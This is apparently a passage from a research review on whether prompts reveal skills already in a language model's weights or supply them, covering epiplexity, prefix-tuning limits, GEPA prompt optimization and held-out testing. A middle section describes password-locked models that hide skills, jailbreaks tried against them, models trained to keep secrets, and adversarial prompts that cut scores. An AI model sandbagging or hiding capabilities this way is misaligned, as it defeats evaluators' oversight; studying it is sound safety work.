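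Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, begin with a similar puzzle. AlphaZero was given only the rules of board games and learned to play them at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules and the training procedure are both short, so by classical measures the finished network contains hardly any information. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited time.

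To an observer with limited computing time, data contains both unpredictable content and structure that the observer could learn. Epiplexity is the amount of that structure, roughly the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit. The output of a good random-number program has almost no epiplexity. A short seed determines every digit, but an observer without the seed can't find the pattern in any reasonable time.

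Epiplexity might help detect prompts that supply a method. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of someone learning about financial crises from simulated price histories. If the learner receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those histories can collapse, because little structure is left to discover. Similarly, a prompt that contains the method should leave a model with little to learn from solved problems. But a cue would also leave little to learn if the model already knew the method.

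To tell these apart, an evaluator could measure how much the model has to learn without the prompt. Finzi and colleagues suggest estimating epiplexity roughly as the area under the learning curve and above its final level. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length is almost the same quantity. They add up the surprisal of each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract the final model's total surprisal on the same number of new answers. Suppose four training answers have surprisals of 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits, and the final model's surprisal is 2 bits on each new answer. The model has then learned 18 − (4 × 2) = 10 bits. With random answers the expected result is zero, because nothing the model learns helps it predict new answers.

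*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill this way takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from training all of them. A hundred weights at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 94 tokens of text. Both results come from changing the weights instead of the prompt, but they make it more plausible that a short prompt can bring out a substantial skill without containing it.

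Donoway and colleagues explain these small amounts partly by arguing that one answer can convey many bits. An example that fits only one of 1,024 equally likely rules removes 10 bits of uncertainty, even if its answer is just "yes". This is possible only if "yes" was very surprising. If one rule in 1,024 predicts "yes", then "yes" has a surprisal of exactly 10 bits. They also suggest, mistakenly, that an answer with little uncertainty of its own can convey many bits on average. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit on average. A person who chooses the example can convey more through the choice of question, and an evaluator should count those bits as part of the prompt.

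### The shortest program that uses the model

The proposal closest to a general measure of what a prompt adds comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. With a model's weights θ available to the program, this becomes:

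C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The information that the model contains about the task is then the amount by which it shortens the program:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a prompt's length by its surprisal under the model, so predictable text adds little. There is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, so they report the lengths of the shortest programs they found, which are upper limits.

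One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Their shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the code for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, the prompt itself took up only about 650 bits. That is about half a bit for each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, far too little to list the numerical answers.

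They also tried untrained networks. The best score they could get from an untrained 7-billion-weight Olmo3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Hsu and Lai's theorem shows that a random network can compute almost any function with a long enough table in its prompt, but the table makes the program long. A random network therefore gets almost no credit on this measure, which is a clear advantage over asking only whether some prompt works.

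The number of bits needed depends heavily on how far training has gone. For the pretrained version of SmolLM3, the GSM8K score kept improving until programs reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), about the size of the whole model. After the developers trained it further to follow instructions and solve problems, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. That further training included problems based on GSM8K's training set, which may explain part of the change.

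Task complexity has two weaknesses as a test of skill. Researchers usually can't measure how much a model contributes, because they don't know the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model. The measure also ignores running time, so the objection about factoring applies here too. A program that tries every possible divisor is very short, even though it would take impractically long on a large number, so a model that could factor such numbers quickly would get almost no credit for it.

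### Caps on tokens, bits and bits per problem

An evaluator who wants a simple rule could cap a prompt's length in tokens, its length in bits or its bits per problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off between a small program and a large one, and report the whole trade-off between length and score instead. Three prompts for a test of 100 four-option questions illustrate the difficulty:

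| Prompt | Tokens or vectors | Bits | Bits per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish that encodes all the answers | 12 | 200 | 2 |
| A page of honest instructions in English | 500 | about 2,500 | about 25 |
| One soft vector of 4,096 numbers | 1 | 65,536 | 655 |

Any cap on prompt length that allows the honest instructions also allows the answer key. A cap of 50 tokens excludes the instructions but leaves room for 850 bits, enough for the answers to 425 such questions. If a vector counts as one token, the same cap leaves room for far more bits.

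A cap on bits deals with the vector and is fairer to plain English, since a model can predict much of an ordinary instruction. The 500 tokens would count as 8,500 bits at the full rate. The cap is harsher on new facts, such as a company's list of 200 product codes. The list may be essential for answering customers' questions, but the model can't predict the codes, so they count at nearly the full rate.

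People can evade a cap on bits by putting the help outside the prompt. If the model can open files, "Use the list in answers.txt" can supply the answers in very few bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out a similar loophole in their own measure, which doesn't count standard software libraries, so someone could hide a whole solution in one. Surprisal also depends on the model that assigns the probabilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose to count tokens instead, partly because a developer can rescale a model's probabilities without changing its greedy output.

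A cap on bits per problem scales with the size of the test, but it leaves no room for instructions on small tests. At 0.1 bits per problem, a test of 100 questions allows 10 bits, which is less than one token. A test of 10,000 questions allows 1,000 bits, but a dishonest evaluator could reach that size by adding 9,900 easy questions to 100 hard ones. The key to the hard questions would then use only 0.02 bits per problem. The two-part rule is harder to fool this way because the model already answers the easy questions correctly, so the prompt saves almost no bits on them. Its comparison also accounts for the bits that enter when someone picks the best of many prompts.

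Any cap loose enough to allow ordinary instructions also allows a short method for doing the task, but some tasks may not have a short method. Nobody knows a short program for translating English into French, for example. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard translation score with a program of 3,992 bits. That is much less than a page of a French dictionary, so nearly all of the knowledge of French must have been in the weights.

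## Experiments on models whose training is known

A prompt's contribution to a success is hard to judge without knowing what the model learned in training. Nobody has read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, so nobody can list the skills they contain. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on tasks they choose, and others train a finished model to hide a skill. In both cases, the researchers know what the model can do before they prompt it, so they can check what a successful prompt implies.

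### A prompt as evidence

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. They describe training as a loop. Each time round, the trainer picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its surprisal. The network never receives the name of the task, so it can predict well only by inferring the task from the sequence so far. The ideal way to do this is Bayes' rule:

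P(task | sequence so far) ∝ P(sequence so far | task) × P(task)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(task) is how often the task comes up in training. The ideal predictor averages the predictions it would make under each task, weighting each by the task's probability. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, makes nearly the same predictions.

In the experiments, each task is a coin with its own probability of landing heads, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), or Laplace's rule. It gives 50% before any flips and 25% after one head in six flips.

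A prompt is then a string of invented flips placed before the real ones. Suppose we want the predictor to keep assigning heads a probability of about 20%. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads gives an estimate of 20.1%, and the next 50 real flips will hardly change it. Genewein and colleagues argue that some long enough prompt of ordinary tokens will always work if the target is a single task from the training mix. A task that never came up in training starts with a probability of zero, and no prompt can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero. This matters only if the task is substantially new. If no training coin had a bias of exactly 20%, coins with nearly the same bias would do instead.

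The apparent rule that prompts can only select skills has a large exception. Genewein and colleagues also describe a training mix in which each sequence starts with a program that determines the rest. The ideal predictor for that mix can be prompted to do anything in a very broad class, as long as someone writes the program. They call the construction artificial, but ordinary training text contains many instructions followed by someone carrying them out. For a model trained on such text, the prompt may select the task "follow these instructions", and the instructions can then supply the method.

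### Prompting networks trained on coin flips

Genewein and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, on 256,000 sequences of 100 coin flips. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers then tried to adapt each network to a new target, either by finding a six-item prefix or by changing the weights.

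With only two tokens, heads and tails, there are 64 hard prefixes of length six, so they tried all of them. A soft prefix consisted of six vectors of 128 numbers each. They fitted these 768 numbers using 256,000 sequences of 50 flips from the target.

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Soft prompts made both networks optimal, and none of the 64 hard prefixes did. Laplace's rule explains why. For an ideal predictor, the best hard prefix has one head and five tails. Without a prefix, the predictor's surprisal over the next 50 flips averages about 2.1 bits more than if it knew the coin's bias. The best hard prefix reduces this excess to about 0.8 bits, because six flips are too few to rule out a coin with a bias of 30%. The soft prompts did better by putting the networks into internal states that no string of flips would have produced. With these prompts, the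 networks' predictions stayed nearly optimal for up to 200 flips, four times the length of the sequences used for tuning.

The second target was a mixture of two coins. Each sequence came from a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and the network had to work out which. The ideal predictor's probability of heads starts at 50% and rises to 68% after one head, but never goes above 80%, however many heads come up. Under Laplace's rule, the probability keeps rising and reaches 92% after ten heads in a row.

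Both coins were in the training mix, but no prefix made either network's predictions optimal. Soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Changing all the weights did, as did some methods that change only part of the network.

The Bayesian account predicts this failure. A predictor that starts by treating all biases as equally likely has beliefs with at most one peak, and more flips only make the peak narrower. The two-coin target has two peaks, at 20% and 80%. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails puts the single peak at 50%, which is neither coin's bias.

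I find the failure more convincing than the success as support for the Bayesian account.

The theory strictly covers only hard prompts, so it did not rule out a soft prompt reaching the second target. By contrast, the first target requires only a constant answer of 20%, which a vector could supply directly.

### Soft prompts for untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also ran the soft-prompt search on networks with random weights. With soft prompts, the untrained transformer came close to the optimum on both the two-coin mixture and the original task of predicting coins of any bias. Hard prefixes didn't help the transformer, and soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM.

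For soft prompts, this result refutes the claim that prompting only selects skills learned in training. The transformer was untrained, so it had no such skills to select. Everything specific to the task must have come from the prompt's 768 numbers, which were fitted to a large sample of the target sequences.

The network did contribute the averaging that attention does even before training. The proportion of heads so far is an average, and it is most of what a predictor of coin flips needs. This may be why the transformer succeeded where the LSTM failed. Counting averaging as an existing skill would save the claim but leave it with little content, since the theorem about random transformers relies on the same averaging to approximate almost any function.

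The untrained transformer's predictions worsened quickly after 50 flips, the length used for tuning. The trained networks' predictions for the single coin worsened much less, so performance on longer sequences might help distinguish a skill in the weights from one in the prompt. But the two results concern different targets, and continuing to predict 20% is easier than tracking an unknown coin.

### What a prefix can redirect

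The coin experiments treat the network mostly as a black box. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove that a prefix can't change how an attention layer divides its attention among the tokens of the problem.

Suppose that, at some position, the layer gives 60% of its attention to one token of the problem, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. A prefix might take half of the attention for itself, leaving 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much as the second. If a is the share that a one-vector prefix takes, the layer's output becomes:

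new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

The vector v depends only on the prefix, so the prefix shifts the output in a fixed direction, and the problem affects only the size of the shift. A longer prefix can shift the output in more directions. Training the weights, unlike adding a prefix, can make the layer attend to different tokens.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers, using prefixes with adjustable vectors in every layer:

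| Tasks in training | Target for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort digits in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1 to each digit, add 2 to each digit | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four tasks | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replace each digit with the number of times it appears | 1% |

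The first network had one layer and one attention head. It learned to look for the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it look for the largest ones first. Changing the weights raised its accuracy on descending order to 85%.

The second network also had one layer, but four heads. Its training examples didn't indicate which task came next, so without a prefix it did each task about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector per layer was enough to pick the task. Choosing one of four equally likely tasks takes only 2 bits, so this is a very pure case of elicitation.

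A one-vector prefix for descending order scored 90% on a network that had learned to sort that way and 0% on one that had not. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the two networks had different numbers of heads.

The last two rows of the table come from a network with 40 layers. Sorting and then adding 1 was not one of its training tasks, but it combines two of them. A prompt can therefore bring out more than the tasks listed in training. The prompt here does supply the instruction to combine the two skills, but that is far less than supplying the skills themselves.

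The 1% result is weaker evidence. The proof about attention applies within a single layer, and Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern of the next, though less flexibly than training can. A transformer needs only two layers to count repeated digits, so a 40-layer network has many more than the task requires. Petrov and colleagues did show that the task can be learned by adjusting few numbers. In a four-layer network, adjusting exactly as many weights as there are numbers in a 12-vector prefix gave 92%, while the prefix gave 0%. But their search may have missed a prefix that works, as Hsu and Lai's search did in a random network for which they had already constructed a working prompt.

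There is also evidence that the attention argument doesn't explain failures in large models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably and still performed badly. They attribute this to a trade-off in prefix length. A long prefix takes so much attention that the model attends too little to the problem, while a short one has little effect on a long problem.

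Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. That inference seems too strong for large models, given these other explanations for failure. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly use toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to real language models.

### Skills hidden behind a password

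Password-locked models bring the method closer to ordinary language models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one, such as Pythia-1B, when it didn't. The researchers therefore knew that the skill was in the weights and that ordinary prompts wouldn't show it.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80% of the training inputs that called for weak answers, to stop other sentences from working. The wrong passwords included "Swordfish are the best fish", strings of chess moves, and sentences close in meaning to the real password, such as "Be careful when reading these questions."

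The password raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems from roughly 3% to roughly 45%. The test had about 2,500 problems, none of them used in the locking, so the password added around 1,000 correct answers. Its two copies total about 20 tokens, which can hold at most about 340 bits, or a third of a bit for each extra answer. Because it holds so little information and contains no mathematics, the password is a very clear example of a prompt that reveals a skill instead of supplying one.

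Without the password, prompting recovered almost nothing. Greenblatt and colleagues put between one and ten solved problems in the prompt, and accuracy didn't rise. Two well-known jailbreaks also failed. One was an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is", and the other was the "grandma" jailbreak, in which the user usually asks the model to play their grandmother. Paraphrases of the password failed unless they were very close to the original wording. Solved examples also failed on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but for that test the researchers had trained the model to give weak answers after a solved example.

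An evaluator who didn't know the password would have tried many sensible prompts and concluded that the model was bad at mathematics. Since the model is known to have the skill, this confirms that many failed prompts can't establish that a skill is missing.

Other hidden skills have been easier to recover. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested password-locked models and a second kind made with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password recovered the hidden skill from both kinds. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only further training worked. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer requires a single correct token, while a program requires a long series of them.

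*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also studied both kinds of model and found that writing the first words of the model's answer for it partially recovered the skill. This method requires neither the password nor solved examples. It goes further than the "Sure, here is" jailbreak, which only asks the model to begin in a certain way.

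What the prompt writer knows also matters. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to keep secrets, then gave them a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, full of examples of an assistant revealing a secret that a user had asked it to keep. This largely failed on every model. A prompt tailored to one model worked better. That model's secret involved instructions in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the prompt contained examples of an assistant decoding such instructions. The researchers left this prompt out of their final comparison because an auditor wouldn't know in advance that the secret took that form.

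All these results depend on how the researchers hid the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they did not specifically try to make the models resistant to jailbreaks. They add that a naturally hidden skill may depend on the context in more complicated ways than a password-locked skill does, and may be less prominent in the model than one it has just been trained to show. Few natural skills are likely to have a single sentence that switches them on.

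### Running the same search on a model without the skill

A password is a fixed sentence that the researchers chose in advance. When someone instead finds a prompt by searching, success on a model that has the skill does not by itself show that the prompt revealed the skill. The same search might also have succeeded on a model without the skill, in which case the prompt probably supplied the skill. The obvious control is to run the search on both models.

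Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran controls of this kind on factual knowledge. Researchers had been testing what language models know by having them fill in blanks in statements of fact, and treated the score as a minimum for the number of facts in the weights. Searching for better prompts raised the scores, and Zhong and colleagues got correct answers for another 6.4% of the facts in a standard test with their own soft prompts. But they suspected that the search was also learning from the facts used to tune the prompts.

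According to *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, optimised prompts can retrieve facts even from models with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* gives part of the explanation, which is that a tuned prompt can pick up the most common answer from the tuning set. If a third of the people in that set were born in London, a prompt that always produces "London" will be right about many new people. Using different facts for tuning and testing doesn't prevent this.

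Genewein and colleagues' untrained networks are a similar control and led to a similar correction. The closest equivalent among studies from 2026 is Vergara-Browne and colleagues' attempt to adapt an untrained model to school mathematics, which failed almost completely.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) used a different control to test programs that automatically rewrite the instructions given to AI agents. It replayed the programs' selection rules with instructions that never changed, so any apparent gain was luck. With one of the models, luck alone matched the reported gains of two programs 56% to 94% of the time. The study also compared which tasks the agents could solve at least once in three attempts. With the rewritten instructions, they solved 57 tasks that they hadn't solved with the original ones, but failed 62 that they had. The replay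 can show that a gain isn't real, but it can't show whether a real gain came from the prompt or the weights.

Random weights are also a limited control, because an untrained network lacks every skill, including reading. A prompt that explains how to carry digits would not help it, even though the prompt supplies a method. A better control would be a twin trained the same way except for the skill in question. With small networks, researchers would only need to leave one task out of the training mix. For password-locked models, they could take a model that had never learned the skill and train it to give the same weak answers. They could then run the same search on both models, with the same number of attempts. Any gain in the twin would have to come from the prompt or the twin's other skills, so a larger gain in the locked model would be evidence of a hidden skill. The twin would need to be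 just as good at following instructions, since otherwise it might score lower only because it made worse use of the help in the prompt.

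## Testing a discovered prompt on problems it was not built for

Most people who want to know what a prompt does have one finished model and a set of problems, but no otherwise identical model that lacks the skill. They can still split the problems into two groups, search for a prompt using one group, and then score the model on the other without changing the prompt.

Suppose a model with no prompt solves 40 of the 100 maths problems in each group, and the search produces two prompts. One lists the answers to the 100 search problems, and the other asks the model to check each step of its work. The scores might be:

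| Prompt | Search problems | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 100 | 40 |
| "Check each step" | 70 | 70 |

The list adds 60 correct answers in the search group and none in the held-out group, because it contains nothing about the held-out problems. The request to check each step adds 30 in both groups, because it mentions no particular problem. A prompt that mixed the two might score 90 in the search group and 55 in the held-out group. Its 15 extra correct answers on held-out problems would be the better measure of how much it helps on new problems. The rest of its gain in the search group could come from stored answers or from luck, since people who try many prompts tend to keep one that happened to suit the problems they tried it on.

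The held-out problems have to differ in substance from those used to find the prompt. If one question asks when a bridge opened and another asks how old it was in 2000, the answer to either reveals the answer to the other. Careful researchers therefore split the problems by topic. They often use three groups: a training set whose answers the search can use, a validation set for choosing among prompts, and a test set saved for the end.

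### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Automatic searches for readable prompts became popular in 2022, when Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose instructions and kept the ones that scored best. In "Large Language Models as Optimizers" (2023), Yang and colleagues also gave the model its earlier instructions and their scores, so that it could try to improve on them. A score doesn't explain what went wrong, though. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added written feedback. Their method works like this:

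1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a simple one, and runs the model on three training problems.
2. A feedback program returns a score and an explanation for each attempt. When the task is to answer questions from Wikipedia, for example, the explanation lists the relevant articles that the system failed to find.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
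4. If the new prompt does better on the same three problems, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In the first step, GEPA can pick any prompt that does best on at least one validation problem, even if another prompt has a better average. It excludes prompts that another prompt in the pool makes redundant. Picking this way keeps the search from using its whole budget on small changes to one prompt that did well early.

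Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025:

| Test | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that require several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
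| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts at problems for each test, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts counts only those GEPA used before it found its best prompt. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidate prompts on the validation set.

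The HotpotQA experiment used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test questions, so the gain of 20 points is about 60 more correct answers to questions that the search never used. The AIME result is much weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems. The model attempted each problem five times, and GEPA's gain is 7 more correct answers in 150 attempts.

IFBench is the strictest of the six tests, because its 58 kinds of instruction don't appear in the training problems. GEPA's gain was smallest on IFBench for both Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Six tests are too few to establish a pattern, but a smaller gain is what we would expect if much of an optimized prompt is specific to the kind of problem it was built for.

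### What one optimized prompt contains

Agrawal and colleagues published their prompts in full, so we can check what they supply. On HotpotQA, the prompt that has GPT-4.1 Mini write the final answer started as a single line and grew to several hundred words. It contains cues, rules for the task and facts:

| Content of the prompt | Kind |
|---|---|
| Work out exactly what the question asks for | Cue |
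| Compare the two summaries of the articles | Cue |
| "incorporate trusted knowledge from your training" if the summaries fall short | Cue |
| Answer a yes-or-no question with one word | Task rule |
| Give a nickname alone, without a sentence around it | Task rule |
| Leave out the nationality when the question asks for a type of company | Task rule |
| The co-creator of the comic *Zombo* was Al Ewing | Fact |
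| Zipcar was a "car-sharing company" | Fact |
| A certain racing driver's nickname was "the thrill from West Hill" | Fact |

The three facts are questions with their answers, and they almost certainly come from the training set, because the rewriting model reads no other questions. They can't explain GPT-4.1 Mini's rise from 38% to 69% on the 300 test questions, because that is a gain of 93 correct answers and three stored answers could account for at most three of them.

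The task rules probably matter much more. Several of them concern how to phrase an answer, which suggests that the model had been losing points for correct answers with extra words. A rule of this kind tells the model what the examiner wants, so part of the gain may reflect no change in how well it finds answers. (GEPA also rewrote the prompt for the search step, where better queries could help it find more.)

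GEPA's prompts contain facts about the task by design, because its standing instructions ask the rewriting model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information". This makes sense for a company that wants a working product, but it means that a GEPA score measures the model together with the information the search added to the prompt. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for an unusual AMD chip. The feedback included passages from technical manuals, and they deliberately searched and scored on the same tasks. The code's average use of the chip's capacity rose from 4% to 31%, and some of the knowledge behind that gain came from the manuals.

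### An answer key that earned nothing

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They applied GEPA to the two prompts of a GPT-5.4 research assistant that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report scored 0 if its answer was wrong, and otherwise scored between 0 and 1 for the quality of its citations. The training and validation sets had 24 questions each and the test set had 500, and no two sets shared a topic.

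The average score rose by 0.202 on the validation set but by only 0.079 on the test set, from 0.702 to 0.781. Nearly half of the words in the winning prompts were an answer key that listed training questions with their answers and source addresses. The key probably doesn't explain the difference between the two gains. The training and validation sets shared no topics, so answers to training questions could hardly have raised the validation score.

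Lumer and colleagues then scored the prompts on the 24 training questions, where an answer key should help most. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. One reason may be that the assistant already answered 92% of these questions correctly, so the key could add little. Some of the answers in the key were also wrong. Lumer and colleagues attribute the larger validation gain to choosing the best prompt on a small set of questions with an unreliable automatic judge.

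The useful part of the prompts was a few rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. When Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key and kept the rules, the prompts retained 57% of the gain on 100 test questions. With so few questions, that figure is very uncertain, and they couldn't rule out that the rules alone made no difference.

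This result also weakens an argument in *P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA as part of a method for training models. *P^2O* argues that GEPA can't succeed by leaking answers, because GEPA discards a prompt that only stores training answers, since it doesn't help with the validation problems. That is right about a prompt that contains only answers, but GEPA accepts or rejects whole prompts, so a useless answer key can survive alongside a useful rule. The paper's other argument is better. In one experiment, GEPA typically processed fewer than 300 of the 1,980 hard problems, so stored answers couldn't explain gains on the rest.

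### Later optimizers and longer prompts

GEPA's gains don't always recur with newer models. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 held-out mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had found their largest gains, it didn't help either model. With Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line prompt it had started from. The two studies set up HotpotQA differently, but newer models probably also do much of what the long prompts covered without being told to.

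The mathematics gains also had different causes in DeepSeek and Qwen. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gains mainly to more answers being complete and readable by the scoring program, so the prompt was largely a cue about format. Qwen seems to have solved more problems.

Other recent methods follow the same general plan. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) have a model diagnose patterns of failure before it revises the prompt. They report gains of up to 12.9 points on three reasoning tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) builds up advice by generating attempts, reflecting on them and curating the lessons. A follow-up, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets a model revise the procedure for collecting lessons. Its prompts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

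At 17 bits per token, an 86,000-token prompt could hold the answers to about 730,000 four-option questions. Counting bits therefore can't rule out that such a prompt contains an answer key, so evaluators have to test the prompt on held-out problems.

Researchers can also keep the answers out of the search. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a search for a few tokens to place at the start of a model's response, without using answers to the problems. GEPA, by comparison, received answers and feedback on 300 problems. The short openings still did better than GEPA's on three mathematics tests, though the comparison included only one GEPA run for each of two models. A few tokens found without access to the answers are very unlikely to contain them, and they leave little room to describe a method for solving the problems.

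### When the prompt supplies a method

The main limit of the held-out test is that a method, such as the rule for carrying, works on new problems too. Further checks can narrow down what a prompt supplied:

| Check | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Use harder or longer problems | A general method or skill from a table or shortcut that covers only small cases |
| Change the wording or format of the problems | Skill at the task from a trick that depends on how the problems look |
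| Give the same prompt to other models | Help that many models can use from a prompt that suits one model |
| Use a scrambled or irrelevant prompt of the same length | The effect of the instructions from the effect of having any extra text |

A prompt that passes the first two checks may still contain a method for solving the problems. Trying the prompt on other models helps most when one of them is known to lack the skill.

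Without such a model, the results are hard to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA built for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts built for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3 8B prompts may have supplied rules that both models needed, or helped both use information they already had. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), by contrast, reports that GEPA's prompts helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they were built for, more than other models, which they didn't reliably help. But all its reported scores are multiples of 1/36. If each test had 36 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's gains were three extra correct answers on one test and two on the other.

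Irrelevant text can also lower a model's score, which complicates the last check. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would do this. One prompt with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model ended by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. An evaluator who used this prompt as the baseline would greatly overestimate the benefit of a new prompt. It is safer to compare the new prompt with several irrelevant ones that were not chosen for lowering the score, and with a run that has no added text.

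### Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers can also deliberately supply a method and measure how much it helps. If a model fails because it doesn't know how to do a task, a clear explanation of the method should improve its performance a lot.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

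Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fell to nearly zero at around eight disks or slightly more, depending on the model. Shojaee and colleagues then added the standard solution to the prompt. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

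Shojaee and colleagues found the same with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and concluded that the models have trouble both finding solutions and carrying out logical steps. Checker Jumping is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because its "algorithm" is an instruction to try every possible move and back up after dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution.

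*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objects that the models could solve the puzzle but failed to write out the solution. Some had stopped partway, writing that they did so to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Lawsen also points out that some larger cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

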